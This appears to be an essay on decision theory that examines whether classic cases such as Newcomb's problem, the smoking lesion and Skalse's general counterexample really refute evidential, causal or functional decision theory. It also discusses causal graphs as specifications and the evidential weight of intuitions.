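Suzie's bet is unusual because the case is fully described. It is CDT that is incomplete, because it needs an account of what would have been different if she had acted otherwise. Most of the other cases leave out a fact or require something impossible. When a defender of a theory points out such a fault, a critic can often repair the case.

| Case | Theory attacked | Missing or inconsistent | Does that theory's advice change? |
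|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | EDT or CDT | Whether the predictor's record holds for each act and for this player; how the predictor works | EDT's does. CDT's changes only in unusual versions, for example if the player might be a simulation |
| Smoking lesion | EDT | How the lesion makes people smoke; what Susan can notice about herself | Yes |
| Baseball bets | EDT | Mary could foil the announcements | Yes, depending on how the predictor arrives at them |
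| Wells's coin and light | EDT | Little | No, if the predictor is more than about 97% reliable |
| Prisoner and red light | EDT | In the first version, what John learns from seeing red "now" | Yes in the first version, no in the repaired one |
| XOR blackmail | EDT | Little | No |
| Transparent boxes | EDT and CDT | No forecast is true of a player who takes both boxes if the big one is full and one if it is empty | No |
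| Bomb | FDT | Whether the simulated woman read the note | Yes |
| Psychopath button | CDT | How likely Paul thinks he is to press | Yes |
| Frustrater | CDT | Whether the player can randomize; whether she has precise credences | Not if she has precise credences and can't randomize |
| Bet on the past | CDT | Nothing in the story | Only from one version of CDT to another |

A "yes" in the last column doesn't clear the theory, because its advice may still be bad in one of the completions.

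### A rule for refutation

An underdescribed case refutes a theory only if some coherent completion keeps both the theory's advice and the judgment that the advice is wrong.

Requiring the advice to be wrong in every completion would make refutation far too hard, since a defender could escape almost any case by adding a helpful fact, such as a barometer in Ruth's hall or a psychiatrist's report on Paul. It would be too lenient to let a critic take the advice from one completion and the judgment from another. The rule above avoids both mistakes, but meeting it is necessary rather than sufficient for refuting a theory, because the judgment also has to be correct.

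The case of the prisoner who can pay to rig a light passes this test. Once Isaacs and Levinstein add the bright and dim flashes, EDT definitely recommends paying, and paying still looks foolish. So the repaired case refutes EDT for anyone who stands by that judgment.

The smoking lesion, as critics usually tell it, fails as a counterexample to EDT. If Susan feels the urge to smoke, EDT recommends smoking. It recommends abstaining if the lesion distorts her reasoning or if she can't discover how strong her desire is. But the confident judgment that she should smoke was about an ordinary smoker, so a critic would have to defend that judgment separately for these stranger cases.

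Adding facts to an incoherent case can't remove the contradiction, so the case has no completions. Therefore, only a repaired version can count against a theory. The baseball bets and Bomb can both be repaired without changing the advice that critics object to.

The rule also applies only to a definite theory. Gallow argues that some supposed problems for CDT are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which say what would be true if something else were. In *Why would you do that?*, a defender of CDT who is unimpressed by all the alleged counterexamples still worries about what exactly the theory should say. *Causal Decision Theory is false* therefore claims too much when it treats Suzie's bet as a refutation of CDT in general. The bet counts only against versions that hold the distant past fixed.

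### Facts chosen to suit a theory

Evidentialists often reply to a case by saying that EDT gives the right advice once all the facts are included. That is a fair reply if the story contains those facts, or if anyone in the agent's position would know them, as the hospital doctor knows that earlier doctors examined their patients before choosing a treatment. But Eells assumed that a rational smoker's training would overwhelm the lesion's effect on her reasoning, and nothing in the story supports this. Causalists can do the same. Arntzenius got the result he wanted for CDT by giving his bettor no credences about which bet the bettor would take.

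One safeguard is to settle the agent's credences before applying either formula. Someone who had never heard of EDT or CDT could read Susan's story and estimate how likely she should think cancer is if she smokes. If a theory's defender uses a different figure, they need a reason that doesn't appeal to the theory's advice.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that without some limit of this kind there would be no dispute left between EDT and CDT. Susan's original credences in cancer were 0.447 if she smokes and 0.073 if she abstains. An evidentialist could replace both with 0.2, the probability CDT uses. Then V(smoke) = −10 and V(abstain) = −20, so EDT recommends smoking without any mention of urges. If evidentialists may justify their credences in any way they like, they can make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

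The usual answer is that a decision theory need not explain where credences come from. EDT covers what an agent should do given her credences, and a theory of evidence covers which credences she should have. Vassend replies that evidentialists themselves wouldn't accept the trick with Susan's figures, since otherwise they wouldn't have developed the tickle and metatickle defenses. He concludes that EDT must restrict how agents justify their conditional probabilities.

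He is right that a restriction is needed, but it needn't be part of EDT. If Susan knows nothing that sets her apart from other people, her evidence supports 0.447 and 0.073, and adopting 0.2 for both would be a mistake about evidence. A player who trusts a 90% accurate predictor can't honestly have the same credence in the million whichever act she supposes. So the theories still conflict in both cases.

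Vassend also says that many evidentialists wanted to keep causation out of decision theory because they found it metaphysically suspect. His argument is a problem for them because they can't easily explain why knowing the causes of a correlation should change anyone's credences. Other evidentialists can treat causal knowledge like any other evidence.

### When doing nothing is best

In Vassend's main case, a woman's computer works well except that it sometimes freezes. She has no technical skill and there is no repair shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone, because doing nothing won't change how it works and tinkering would probably make it worse. The case involves no predictor and no hidden common cause of the act and the outcome.

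In his formal version, a system has two parts, U and X, each of which can be in state 1 or state 2. The state of U influences the state of X, and the system works only if the two match. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either state and X matches it 90% of the time. The agent can force X into state 1, force it into state 2, or leave the system alone and go to the cinema. Forcing X breaks its connection with U, so the system then works only half the time.

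Vassend thinks a good decision theory should be able to represent two claims that together explain why she should go to the cinema:

1. Supposing that she leaves the system alone doesn't change her credence that it will work.
2. Supposing that she interferes lowers that credence.

He proves that EDT can't represent both. In EDT, the claims become

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)
P(works | interfere) < P(works)

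Her overall credence that the system works is an average of her credences given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. It is therefore inconsistent for one of these credences to equal the average while the others are below it. Vassend assumes only that the agent could consistently add credences about her own acts, not that she already has them. CDT avoids the inconsistency because it uses a separate probability distribution for each intervention and keeps the original distribution if she leaves the system alone.

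The proof has an exception. If she is certain that she will leave the system alone, the other acts have no weight in the average, and both claims can be true. (Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts with zero probability, so P(works | interfere) can still be 0.5.) The contradiction arises only if she gives some credence to interfering. In that case, she should reject the first claim. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will interfere. Then

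P(works) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

and learning that she will go to the cinema should raise her credence to 0.9, because it rules out the possibility that she will break something.

EDT ranks the acts correctly either way. If a working system is worth 1, leaving it alone scores 0.9 and interfering scores 0.5. Vassend accepts that EDT can rank the acts correctly if we replace the first claim with one on which leaving the system alone makes it *more* likely to work. But he thinks this creates another problem. If the agent's computer has frozen about once every three weeks, it seems natural for her to be 2/3 confident that it will get through next week. Under EDT she can't simply adopt that figure, because her credence also depends on whether she will tinker with the computer. She would need a view about what she will do before she could have one about anything she might influence.

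This drawback seems small. Nobody tinkered with the computer in the weeks she is counting, so 2/3 is the right credence *given that she leaves it alone*. If there is a 10% chance that she will tinker, and the computer would then have only a 1/3 chance of lasting the week, her overall credence should be about 0.63. A causalist betting on the computer would need the same figure. Vassend also points out that people often lack precise probabilities and choose by reasoning from his two claims. An evidentialist can reason just as simply that a computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she opens it up. That comparison needs neither exact figures nor an overall credence, so EDT can handle the case.

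### Causal graphs as specifications

Writing the whole problem down as a model is a more systematic way to stop people from choosing convenient facts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. For Newcomb's problem, the main variables are the player's choice, the predictor's forecast and the player's winnings, with arrows from the choice and the forecast to the winnings. The graph also includes the player's decision rule and the mechanism that produces the forecast. An arrow runs from the rule to that mechanism, because the predictor responds to what kind of chooser she is.

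A graph without numbers isn't a full specification. Sjölander calls such a diagram "merely a heuristic device" until its author says how each variable depends on its causes. Suppose, then, that the player's rule is equally likely to be "take one" or "take both", that she always follows it, and that the forecast matches it 99% of the time. The three theories use the same model in different ways:

| Theory | What it does with the model | One box | Two boxes |
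|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Sets the choice and leaves the rule and forecast alone | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| FDT | Sets the rule, which also changes the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Drawing the graph can also expose a contradiction. If both boxes are transparent and the forecast depends on the player's choice, the graph has an arrow from the choice to the forecast and another back to the choice, forming a loop, which these graphs don't allow. Making the forecast depend on her rule instead removes the loop, as in the repaired versions of the story where the predictor forecasts what she would do if the box were full.

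But someone still has to decide which arrows to draw in the graph. Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories, can have the same track record as one who studies each player's rule. In a graph of the sorting method, however, arrows run from a player's category to both her rule and the forecast, and none runs from her rule to the forecast.

Even the meaning of an intervention can be unclear. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a player faces an opponent with identical source code, which will compile into the same policy for both. *Characterising Decision Theories* distinguishes two ways to intervene on the player's policy, each with a graph that fits the story. One changes the physical result of compiling her own copy and leaves her twin's policy as it was, while the other changes how the code compiles everywhere and so changes her twin's policy too. FDT uses the second and recommends cooperating.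 A version of CDT that chooses policies but uses the first recommends defecting.

Estimating the probabilities also takes judgment. According to the paper, the probabilities for EDT can come from watching similar agents make the same choice. Those for CDT can come from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. Both methods require deciding which agents count as similar, and Susan faced the same reference-class problem.

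The paper also describes an "updateless" version of EDT, which scores decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed. It recommends the same choices as FDT in Newcomb's problem, the transparent version and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, so these cases can't decide between the two theories. It would also recommend that the prisoner keep his dollar, since a rule of paying is no evidence about the coin before he sees a flash. The paper says this theory seems to differ from FDT only in cases philosophers consider "questionably well-defined", such as the smoking lesion, and is therefore probably an adequate substitute. This dismisses the smoking lesion too quickly, because if the lesion affects people's decision rules, as in the version where it distorts their reasoning, the case is coherent and the two theories disagree about it.

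### A problem case for any theory

Even completely specifying a decision problem doesn't settle what makes a theory's advice wrong. By one tempting standard, a theory fails if followers of some other theory would do better. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a method for constructing counterexamples that seems to make every theory fail by this standard.

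Let T be any theory that always permits at least one act. A player can take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if T permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it otherwise. The player knows this.

| What T permits | Opaque box | A follower of T gets | Someone else could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
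| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the last row, a follower of T might do as well as anyone, but following T doesn't guarantee it. Adding a special instruction to T for this problem doesn't help, because the recipe can then produce a new problem for the revised theory.

Skalse explains why the usual complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply. Nobody has to predict the player's choice, since setting up the boxes requires only working out what T permits. The boxes are the same for every player, so followers of T can't say they had worse opportunities. Each player's winnings depend only on which box she takes, not on the theory she follows.

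For CDT, however, the problem is coherent only if the player hasn't fully worked out what her theory permits. Let p be her credence that CDT permits the opaque box. Then

U(opaque) = 2,000 × (1 − p)
U(transparent) = 1,000

If p is 0.5 or less, CDT permits the opaque box, so it is empty and p should be 1. If p is above 0.5, CDT permits only the transparent box, so the opaque one contains $2,000 and p should be 0. No value of p is correct for a player who can follow this reasoning. Lewis found a similar contradiction when he imagined a predictor who rewards choices that are irrational according to EDT. If the contents depend instead on what CDT would permit given the player's *starting* credences, there is no contradiction, but she can work out what is in the opaque box and take whichever box is better.

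One of Skalse's own responses is that followers of T and of a rival theory may not face the same problem. He calls two problems physically equivalent if they have the same states, acts, consequences and utilities, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Players who know which theories they follow can face the boxes in physically and experientially equivalent situations and still have different credences about what their own choices indicate. If problems must be epistemically equivalent to count as the same, the recipe doesn't show that one theory does better than another in the same problem.

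This response also affects Newcomb's problem, where players who know which theory they follow have different expectations about the opaque box, as Weatherson pointed out in reply to Ahmed. One-boxers therefore can't use the response to dismiss Skalse's recipe and then compare their winnings with two-boxers' winnings. Skalse notes that people who can't predict their own choices could still face the same problem, and that some readers may find this result undesirable.

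Another response is that T's advice may be right even though a rival earns more. T's followers get $1,000 if it permits only the transparent box, but could get nothing if it permitted the opaque one. Still, someone who ignores T and takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to have chosen badly either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two people face different problems. In any case, a critic needs a better reason to call an act irrational than that someone with another theory would have earned more.

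### How much intuitions count

When a case counts against a theory, the reason is usually an intuition about the case. Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that such an intuition can never conclusively refute a theory. A philosopher who rejects a theory because of an imagined case also assumes that judging imagined cases is a good way to discover the truth. If the theory and the intuition conflict, either the theory or that assumption could be wrong.

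Mizrahi compares this to an objection to Copernicus. If the Earth moved around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, but nobody could see this shift. Critics took this as evidence that the Earth stood still, wrongly assuming that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible without a telescope. He thinks that philosophers who rely on intuitions must first show that the method is reliable, as Galileo had to do for the telescope. It isn't enough to say that there is no better method, since the best one available might still be bad.

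But the premise of an argument by counterexample is that the act is irrational, which can be true however anyone came to believe it. The argument has no premise about intuitions. Mizrahi's point is better understood as a limit on how sure a critic can be that the premise is true.

That limit is severe for Newcomb's problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports an early PhilPapers survey in which 31.4% of 931 philosophy faculty favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Among those who chose a side, about 60% of faculty were two-boxers, compared with 47% of undergraduates, and specialists in decision theory favoured two-boxing even more strongly. Studying the problem may help people see it more clearly, but training may also teach them the standard answer, or people who accept that answer may be more likely to stay in the field.

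*How to not do decision theory backwards* objects more fundamentally to relying on verdicts about cases. To judge that someone should choose an act is to claim that there are decisive reasons for it. So any justification for the verdict has to come from those reasons, and the feeling that it is right adds nothing to them. Intuitions about cases can only help people find reasons, which they should then judge on their own merits.

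The essay illustrates this with two verdicts that its author finds compelling. Susan should smoke, apparently because choosing isn't about managing the news. A player should cooperate with an exact copy of herself, apparently because the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same. But cooperating for that reason looks like managing the news. FDT can accommodate both verdicts by treating the player as an algorithm that both copies run. The essay objects that people should accept this view of themselves only if they have grounds for it other than that it delivers the verdict they want.

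A natural reply is that a strong intuition may reflect good reasons that nobody has put into words. The author answers that intuitions deserve this trust only if people have had good feedback on similar judgments, or have tested how often they were right. Chess players get such feedback, but nobody finds out whether they were right about Newcomb's problem. The author would take seriously a well-designed study of how often such intuitions have been right, but hasn't seen anyone cite one.

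Many decision theorists still treat verdicts as data for a theory to fit. Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed's cases support EDT, and concludes that we need a new theory to get them all right. Wedgwood similarly designs a theory in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* to stay as close as possible to CDT while accommodating Egan's counterexamples.

The essay is right that a critic should be able to say what is wrong with an act. But general principles also rest on intuition, and people often discover what they think of a principle by applying it. Spencer and Wells, for example, rejected the principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing because of what it recommends in the Semi-Frustrater. Someone who gave no weight to verdicts about cases couldn't reject a principle for that reason.

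Readers of a far-fetched case may also not be responding to the case as described. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss Newcomb problems with time travel that other philosophers have used to support evidential choices, and grant that these have "some intuitive pull". But few readers can be confident that they have set aside everything they ordinarily believe about the past. Elga had the same worry about his electrical outlets and stun gun.

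A critic can check for this by changing the details of a story without changing its structure. The prisoner's case still counts against EDT when twins replace the memory loss and a $100 fine replaces the torture. EDT recommends paying up to $2 to make the fine seem about 3 percentage points less likely, and this still looks like a waste of money. Suzie's bet is less robust, since two-boxers may judge it differently when the same payoffs are presented as a Newcomb problem with an entry fee.
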